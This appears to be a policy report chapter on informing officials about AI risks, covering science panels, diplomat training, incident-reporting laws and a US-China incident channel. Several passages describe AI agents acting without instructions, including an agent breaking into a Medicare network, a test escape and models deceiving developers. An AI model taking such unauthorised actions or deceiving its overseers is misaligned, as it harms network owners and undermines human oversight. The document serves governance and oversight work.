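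Legislators can still influence negotiators indirectly, through questions, budgets and votes on treaties. The September letter asked Burnham to seek an international agreement, and twelve days later Miliband made a promise to the Security Council that met part of that request. But he had just listened to the heads of the AI companies, and the letter may have had nothing to do with his promise.

Common knowledge might be more useful between governments than inside a parliament. Suppose an American AI agent breaks into a Chinese network, and Washington reports over the incident channel that nobody ordered it. Chinese officials may know that agents do this. But if they think Washington assumes they don't know, they could take the report for a cover story, and American officials who foresee this might delay sending it. A short joint statement acknowledging that agents have acted without instructions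 would remove some of that doubt. The officials who draft it would first have to know about the cases.

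## Proposals for briefing officials better

An official could learn how AI agents have failed from a scientific report, a course, a colleague with technical training, or a notice that a company is legally required to send. Governments, think tanks and researchers have proposed more of each. The proposals address different problems in how officials are informed. A course might help a diplomat who has never heard of loss of control, but it would not have sped up the passage of OpenAI's email through the Australian government. Few organisers of these efforts have published evidence that officials know more afterwards.

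### Scientific assessments

Two international groups of scientists assess AI for governments. The older one produces the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of Britain's November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. Bengio chairs it, and about a hundred experts contributed to the second full edition, published in February 2026. The UN General Assembly created the other group, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025 and asked it for a summary report every year. Governments discussed the panel's first report in Geneva in July. Its members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity.

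Both groups are most helpful to foreign ministries that have no engineers. The United Nations Foundation's *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026) summarises a February meeting at which ambassadors, UN officials and experts discussed what the UN panel would need. Participants warned that the panel could claim too little, so that uncertainty paralyses policy, or too much, out of false certainty or a narrow perspective. They wanted it to state disagreements openly and explain the assumptions behind them. They also recommended a small core writing team with real authority, like those used by other scientific panels.

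Stating a disagreement usefully is hard. The first full safety report, from January 2025, recorded that some experts thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it modestly likely but severe enough to deserve attention. A negotiator learns from this that experts disagree, but not how many hold each view or what evidence would change their minds. Lifland's reply to Amodei was more useful on this point because it named the two quantities their disagreement seemed to depend on.

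Panels that write by consensus may also leave out the worst case. In 2007 the UN's climate panel projected that seas would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. The range excluded any future acceleration in the flow of ice sheets, which the panel judged too uncertain to quantify. The panel stated the exclusion, but a reader who remembered only the range would have taken 59 centimetres for the upper limit. An AI panel could print a minority's estimate and reasons beside the majority's. Governments could then choose the estimate that suited them, but they already interpret a vague consensus as they like, and this way the minority's reasons would be on record.

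Careful review takes time, and AI can advance before a report is published. Writing on the 2025 safety report ended on 5 December 2024. By the time it came out on 29 January, OpenAI had announced striking results from a new model, o3, and Bengio had to add a note about them. His team published two shorter updates between the full editions, in October and November 2025.

More frequent updates can make a panel's capability figures more accurate. Suppose a panel publishes once a year and closes its text two months before publication. The evidence in its latest edition is then eight months old on average and 14 months old just before the next edition. If the length of task that AI agents can complete doubles every four months, the panel's figure is too low by a factor of 4 at eight months and about 11 at 14 months. With an edition every six months, the average age falls to five months and the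 maximum to eight, and the factors fall to about 2.4 and 4. A panel could therefore make frequent, light updates to its capability figures and keep the slow review for questions such as whether a safeguard works.

Neither group can do much for a government that distrusts it. The General Assembly appointed the UN panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. TIME reported that the United States had also declined to back that month's safety report. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, who worked on the UN's 2024 digital agreement, said on the podcast *Global Dispatches* that some developing countries had asked whether "safety" was a way to deny them the technology. She thinks more governments now accept that they need to discuss safety. Nearly half the UN panel's members come from developing regions, so developing countries may be less suspicious of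 its warnings.

Bengio chairs one group and co-chairs the other, so a delegate who finds the same judgement in both reports should not count it as two independent confirmations.

### Courses and primers for diplomats

The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a think tank in Geneva, offers the most training aimed at people who negotiate over AI. Digital Watch's *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance* lists a three-part briefing series for diplomatic missions in Geneva, courses in English and French for missions in New York, live AI demonstrations, and workshops for diplomats who were negotiating the UN panel and the Global Dialogue. A demonstration could especially help someone who still thinks of AI as a chatbot, because they would see an agent carry out a task. The profile gives no attendance figures or test results. The institute was set up to reduce global catastrophic risks, so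 its teachers have a view on which dangers matter most.

Harvard's Belfer Center has written *AI for Diplomats*, a primer for those who cannot attend a course. It explains how developers train a language model and why a conversation with one is partly an illusion, since the software sends the earlier messages back to the model with each new one. It also suggests questions to ask about any system a ministry wants to buy, such as where it fails and whether an adversary can manipulate it.

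But the primer is mostly about AI as a tool for diplomats, so a diplomat who read only the primer would be better prepared to use a translation tool than to negotiate over incident reports. It does not discuss agents that act outside their instructions, and it does not date its claims about what AI can do. It lists systems that will "increasingly be able to interact" and coordinate tasks as a future trend, but OpenAI's agents did both in July 2026.

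Jérôme Duberry of the Geneva Graduate Institute studies what diplomats need to know about AI. He argues that they need to understand both the technology and its effects on society, and that training should suit different cultures. The resources he recommends, listed in UN Geneva's *AI x Multilateralism*, include *Elements of AI*, a free online course first released in 2018, and *AI 2027*, the scenario that Vance read. The course covers basics that have not changed much and the scenario is one group's forecast, so neither documents how AI systems failed in 2026.

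Attendance is a problem when training is optional. In 2022 Congress required the government to offer AI training to federal procurement staff. The programme had fewer than 15,000 registrations in 2024, although the Pentagon alone has 186,000 such staff, according to the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*. Even if every registration had come from the Pentagon, the programme would have covered only 8% of its procurement staff. The institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, proposes making the course part of the certification that procurement staff already need. A foreign ministry could similarly require half a day of training before anyone joins an AI delegation.

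None of these descriptions of training for diplomats includes a before-and-after test. An institute could easily run one and compare trained diplomats with those still waiting for a place. ControlAI could do the same with legislators. Another test six months later would show whether participants remembered what they had learned.

### Technical staff inside ministries

Officials who take a course on AI still need someone to ask when questions come up months later. Several foreign ministries have appointed science advisers to give this kind of ongoing advice. The US State Department did so in 2000, the British Foreign Office in 2009 and Japan's foreign ministry in 2015. Denmark sent an ambassador to the technology industry in 2017. An adviser who knows the delegation can warn a minister in advance that an AI system's escape from a test matters even if it causes no harm, which the minister might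 miss in a written report. But most of these advisers cover all of science, from vaccines to fisheries, so a ministry would have to free one from other duties to follow AI properly.

Fellowships bring in specialists for a year or two. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed scientists in congressional offices since 1973. When an outside organization pays the salary, the office gets an expert for little or no money, but the organization may have its own aims. In 2023 Politico reported that a foundation financed mainly by a Facebook co-founder was paying for fellows who worked on AI policy in Congress, and that critics thought the fellows focused too much on long-term risks. The fellows may have given excellent advice, but members of Congress should know who pays the people who select the information they receive.

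The US government could pay for more specialists itself, but it cannot match industry salaries. Federal pay is capped at $195,200 for most staff and $250,600 for the most senior, while the America First Policy Institute puts median pay for software engineers at AI companies above $500,000. The institute wants Congress to spend $50 million on the U.S. Tech Force, which plans to place 1,000 technologists in agencies for one or two years. The money would cover a third of their salaries, which implies an average salary of about $150,000. More than 35,000 people expressed interest in the first month, so apparently many would accept lower pay for a limited time.

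The institute also proposes a reserve of industry experts who would keep their jobs and work for the government for up to 130 days a year. Agencies would get people with recent experience of frontier models, but an engineer could hardly judge their own employer's model impartially. The White House took the opposite approach to industry ties when it removed Collin Burns over his past at Anthropic. Reservists could do useful work with less conflict by advising on a competitor's published tests or explaining incidents to diplomats, as long as the officials they advise know where they work.

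The America First Policy Institute wants the Commerce Department's testing centre to do horizon scanning, which means noticing developments before they become urgent. The centre would send a quarterly report, with a classified annex, to the national security adviser, cabinet secretaries and the leaders of the relevant congressional committees. The report would reach the people who brief negotiators and would never be more than a few months old. But the institute wants it to cover competition with other countries, so it could leave out how AI agents fail. Two pages on recent incidents would fill that gap with little extra work.

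The centre has 20 to 30 full-time staff and had received only $30 million in total since 2024, by the institute's count. The institute recommends giving it $50–100 million a year and writing its mission into law, so that a new administration could not easily redirect it. Protecting the State Department's Bureau of Emerging Threats in the same way would keep some expertise closer to the diplomats.

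### Technology offices and a select committee

Congress once had its own scientific advisers at the Office of Technology Assessment, which opened in 1974 and wrote about 750 reports before it closed. A board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, oversaw about 140 permanent staff. Like the UN panel now, the office set out options without recommending a policy. It cost roughly $20 million a year.

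The office could still reach blunt conclusions. In 1984 a paper that the physicist Ashton Carter wrote for it concluded that a near-perfect shield against nuclear missiles was too remote a prospect to base policy on, which angered supporters of President Reagan's plan to build one. After Republicans won Congress in 1994, they stopped the office's funding as part of a cut to the legislature's own budget. Its equally divided board, which had protected its neutrality, could not prevent this. Critics complained that the office's studies took too long, often more than a year.

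Congress never repealed the law that created the Office of Technology Assessment, so it could reopen the office by funding it. On AI, the reopened office would have to publish faster than it did before. One model is Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, founded in 1989, which publishes short briefing notes, usually four pages long, that outside experts review. A short note marked with its date would suit a legislator's staff better than a study that takes two years.

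Several Democrats prefer a select committee, a panel that draws members from existing committees to work on one subject. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed one in September, and Solender reported that Ted Lieu had privately pitched the idea to House leaders. Senator Ben Ray Luján made a similar call at the end of that month, according to Keith's *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (2026). The Center for American Progress's *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* (2026) argues for one with members from both chambers, mainly because of the danger from AI that automates AI research.

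The idea of a select committee on AI gained force after Democrats won both chambers in November. Senator John Hickenlooper urged it in letters to the two candidates for Senate leader, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen. "There's a perception that we haven't done anything," he said of Congress's record in *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*, an Associated Press story published by WFTV. Van Hollen supported a joint committee. Ron Wyden, who is due to chair the finance committee, wanted to see the details first. The Republican Ted Cruz said that taking AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense", but he hoped the parties could agree on catastrophic risk.

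Schumer had not taken a position on the committee by 1 December, when he won the leadership vote, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In the House, Hakeem Jeffries, the expected Speaker, has not ruled out the committee, but some incoming committee chairs are lobbying against it to protect their own jurisdiction. The rules that the new Congress adopts in January are expected to settle which select committees it will have, according to National Law Review's *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (2026).

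The House created a select committee on climate change in 2007. Existing committee chairs resisted, so it could hold hearings but not write bills. The House's main climate bill went through the energy committee in 2009 and later died in the Senate, and Republicans abolished the select committee in 2011. A similar compromise on AI would disappoint people who want quick legislation, but the committee could still question testers and companies in public and leave a record for negotiators' staff to read.

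Schumer's closed forums in 2023 left no such record. Hickok and Rotenberg add that the report that followed emphasised funding for AI and contained little about safeguards. They point to the 9/11 Commission, which held public hearings even though its subject was national security. A select committee could follow that example and meet in private only to discuss matters such as an unpatched security flaw. It would also need a way to inform members who don't sit on it, since some already see the committee as a reason not to study AI themselves.

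### Independent testing and access to company data

Better staff and committees still need information, and much of it is held inside the companies. In the foreword to the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, retired general Jack Shanahan and IST head Philip Reiner call for more capacity to test AI inside and outside government. They think this would do more to settle disagreements about control than building stronger models faster.

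A tester with no legal right to see a model needs the company's goodwill. A harsh public report could end that access, so the tester might soften the wording or give the report only to officials. Voluntary access is fast, because a company can hand over a model weeks before release without a court order. A law that guaranteed access would let testers be more frank, but companies might then supply only what the law listed. The best arrangement is probably voluntary early access backed by a legal power to require it, plus a rule that the tester publishes the model version, test date and main result even when the details stay secret.

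A lack of money also limits how independently agencies can test AI models. Testing large models takes a lot of computing power, and classified tests need secure machines. The America First Policy Institute reports that US Central Command obtained 28 advanced Nvidia chips for classified work in 2025, which the command's chief data officer described as a huge amount by the Defense Department's standards. Commercial data centres used tens or hundreds of thousands that year. An agency with so few chips may have to run its tests on a company's computers, where the company could see what the agency is looking for.

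Congress will have another way to obtain company records from 3 January 2027, when Democrats take control and gain the power to issue subpoenas. Hendrix and Jackson (2026), in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, track what lawmakers say they will investigate, which includes AI companies, chips, data centres and surveillance. In late November, Jeffries promised to investigate Nvidia. Subpoenas could produce the American equivalent of the Australian emails and supply some of the missing dates for the summer's incidents. But they work slowly, and a company that expects a hostile hearing will have its lawyers review every page, so subpoenas are more useful for finding out why a warning failed than for delivering a new one.

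### Incident reports that the law requires

Governments could pass laws requiring AI developers to report to them, rather than depend on goodwill, as Australia did when OpenAI wrote to it. California and New York have passed such laws, and the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. A voluntary European code sets reporting deadlines for companies that use it to comply with the Act.

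| Rules | Deadline for a first report |
|---|---|
| California, in force since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, from January 2027 | 72 hours |
| European code of practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

In all three, the deadline runs from when the company learns of the incident. OpenAI had recorded the Medicare break-in by 12 August. Counted from that date, a 15-day limit would have required a report by 27 August, two weeks before the actual email, and a 72-hour limit would have required one by 15 August. Neither would have shortened the longer wait before OpenAI noticed the break-in. To shorten such waits, a law would have to require companies to monitor their agents or review old test runs at fixed intervals, which would cost them far more than filing a report.

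The definition of a reportable incident matters as much as the deadline for reporting it. California's law covers a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer. The Medicare agent injured nobody, so the law would probably not have required a report. Even if it had, the report would have gone to California's emergency office, not to Canberra. A law meant to inform negotiators would also need to cover intrusions that do no visible harm and specify who should pass the news abroad.

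Early accounts of a computer intrusion are often wrong, so short reporting deadlines produce mistakes. Regulators can allow for this by asking for a few facts at once and a full account later, as they do under the European code. They should treat near misses more leniently. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes in confidence to a system that NASA runs, and the aviation regulator generally does not punish an unintentional error if the pilot reports it within ten days. Laboratories might be more open about harmless escapes if regulators made them a similar promise. The promise should not cover a company that hides harm to others.

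### The channel between Washington and Beijing

Bessent promised in November that the incident channel would carry prompt warnings, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither side had announced who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. After the Shenzhen summit, Trump promised "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would be or when the two governments would negotiate them.

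**Triggers.** According to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), the United States had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security. Under that proposal, a duty officer would have to decide what counts as a threat, and Australian officials had just rated an AI agent's break-in "low". A trigger based on observable facts would be easier to apply. After the Chernobyl accident, states agreed in 1986 to notify one another of nuclear accidents that could spread significant radiation across a border, whatever the cause. The equivalent trigger for AI might be an AI system entering a network in the other country without the network owner's permission. Officials would then have to send a notice before they had settled whether anyone ordered the intrusion, the question on which the other side is least likely to trust them.

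Such a broad trigger could fill the channel with notices of trivial events. The two governments could limit the trigger to frontier systems at first and review the first six months of notices together.

**Contact points.** The two sides have no matching institutions for AI, so each would have to name an office. Washington and Moscow solved a similar problem in 1987 by setting up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which are staffed around the clock and exchange notices in agreed formats. A standard form is easier for a tired officer to fill in and prevents some translation mistakes. For AI, the form might have fields for when the event began, which networks it affected, whether the system is still running, whether anyone is known to have ordered its actions, and whom to call. Each office would also depend on the technical staff and company reports that Triolo thought the channel would need.

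No public deadline exists for giving notice of an AI incident. A first notice within 24 hours of a government learning of an incident, and a fuller one within a week, would be demanding but possible. Regular tests of the channel are just as important. Operators of the hotline that Washington and Moscow opened in 1963 sent each other a test message every hour so that they would find any fault before a crisis. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) also calls for regular contact before the first emergency.

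Military channels between the United States and China have an uneven record. Beijing suspended one hotline in August 2022, after the Speaker of the House visited Taiwan, and agreed in November 2023 to restore it, but the two sides have used it little since, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. Routine meetings have fared better in 2026. Officers discussed maritime safety in Hawaii in May and in Shanghai in November, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). Officials from both defence departments also met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communication. Global Times describes this as the fourth such meeting, and UA.News as the first.

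If a political quarrel can close the AI channel along with other talks, the channel may close just when it is needed. The two governments could agree now to keep sending incident notices when other talks stop. They could not enforce this agreement, but an official who wanted to keep sending notices could cite it.

Washington will probably resist anything beyond a warning system. Stan quotes Kratsios as insisting that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", which makes joint investigations unlikely. Each notice also gives a rival some information about what the sender's systems can do. A short form with no technical description of the attack would reveal less and still serve the channel's main purpose.

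### What makes a briefing good

All of these channels end in a page or a few sentences that someone writes for an official. A good briefing gives the date of each claim, the source of each number and the writer's confidence. It also includes the best argument against the conclusion, the interests of the people it relies on, and the decision it is meant to inform. American intelligence agencies already have similar rules for their analysts, who must describe their sources, explain their uncertainty and consider other explanations.

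Briefings should state confidence as a number. In 1951 American analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had helped produce the estimate, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Official scales for such words have not fully solved the problem, because the scales differ. "Likely" means 55–80% in an American intelligence report and at least 66% in a report by the UN's climate panel. Two officials using different scales could therefore agree that an AI risk is "likely" while having different probabilities in mind.

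Summaries have to include the dissent recorded in the full assessment. The classified American estimate of October 2002 on Iraq's weapons included an objection from the State Department's intelligence bureau, which did not find the case for an active nuclear weapons programme compelling. The white paper that the government published that month left the objection out, so its readers would not have known that the agencies disagreed.

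Suppose an aide is preparing an American official for the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December 2026, and the draft contains this sentence: "AI agents can now carry out complex tasks with little human supervision." It is true but nearly useless. It does not specify which agents, what tasks or how often they succeed, and someone could have written it at any time in the past two years. A better version would be:

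In March 2026 the testing organisation METR evaluated an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and estimated that it succeeds about half the time on tasks, mostly in software, that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. METR's tests are unreliable above that length, so the true figure could be higher. If the UN panel's estimate of the trend has held, the best models can now handle tasks two to five times as long, but METR has not confirmed this. Our confidence is moderate for software and low for other work. Critics argue that test tasks are tidier than real jobs, so agents would do worse in practice. METR does not take payment from AI companies for evaluations but depends on them for access to unreleased models. The length of the tasks that models can complete bears on whether the incident channel should cover agents that companies leave running unattended.

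The range of two to five comes from the nine months between the test and the summit. If the task length doubles every seven months, it grows over that period by a factor of 2^(9/7), or about 2.4. If it doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 2^(9/4), or about 4.8. An aide who counted from May, when METR published the result, would get a lower range, so the briefing should give the date of the test. The aide should also explain that 16 hours is the time a person would need for the task. An agent may finish it much faster, and a negotiator who mistook the figure for running time might propose a rule that exempts short runs.

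Many officials will not read a paragraph that long, so the aide could put one sentence above it: "In March, the best AI agent tested could do about half of the software jobs that take a person two days, and we should assume that newer agents can do more." The official can repeat that in a meeting and find the support underneath. The aide may not have time to check every line with an outside expert, but can send the number and its source to someone at the testing centre and ask whether there is a newer figure.
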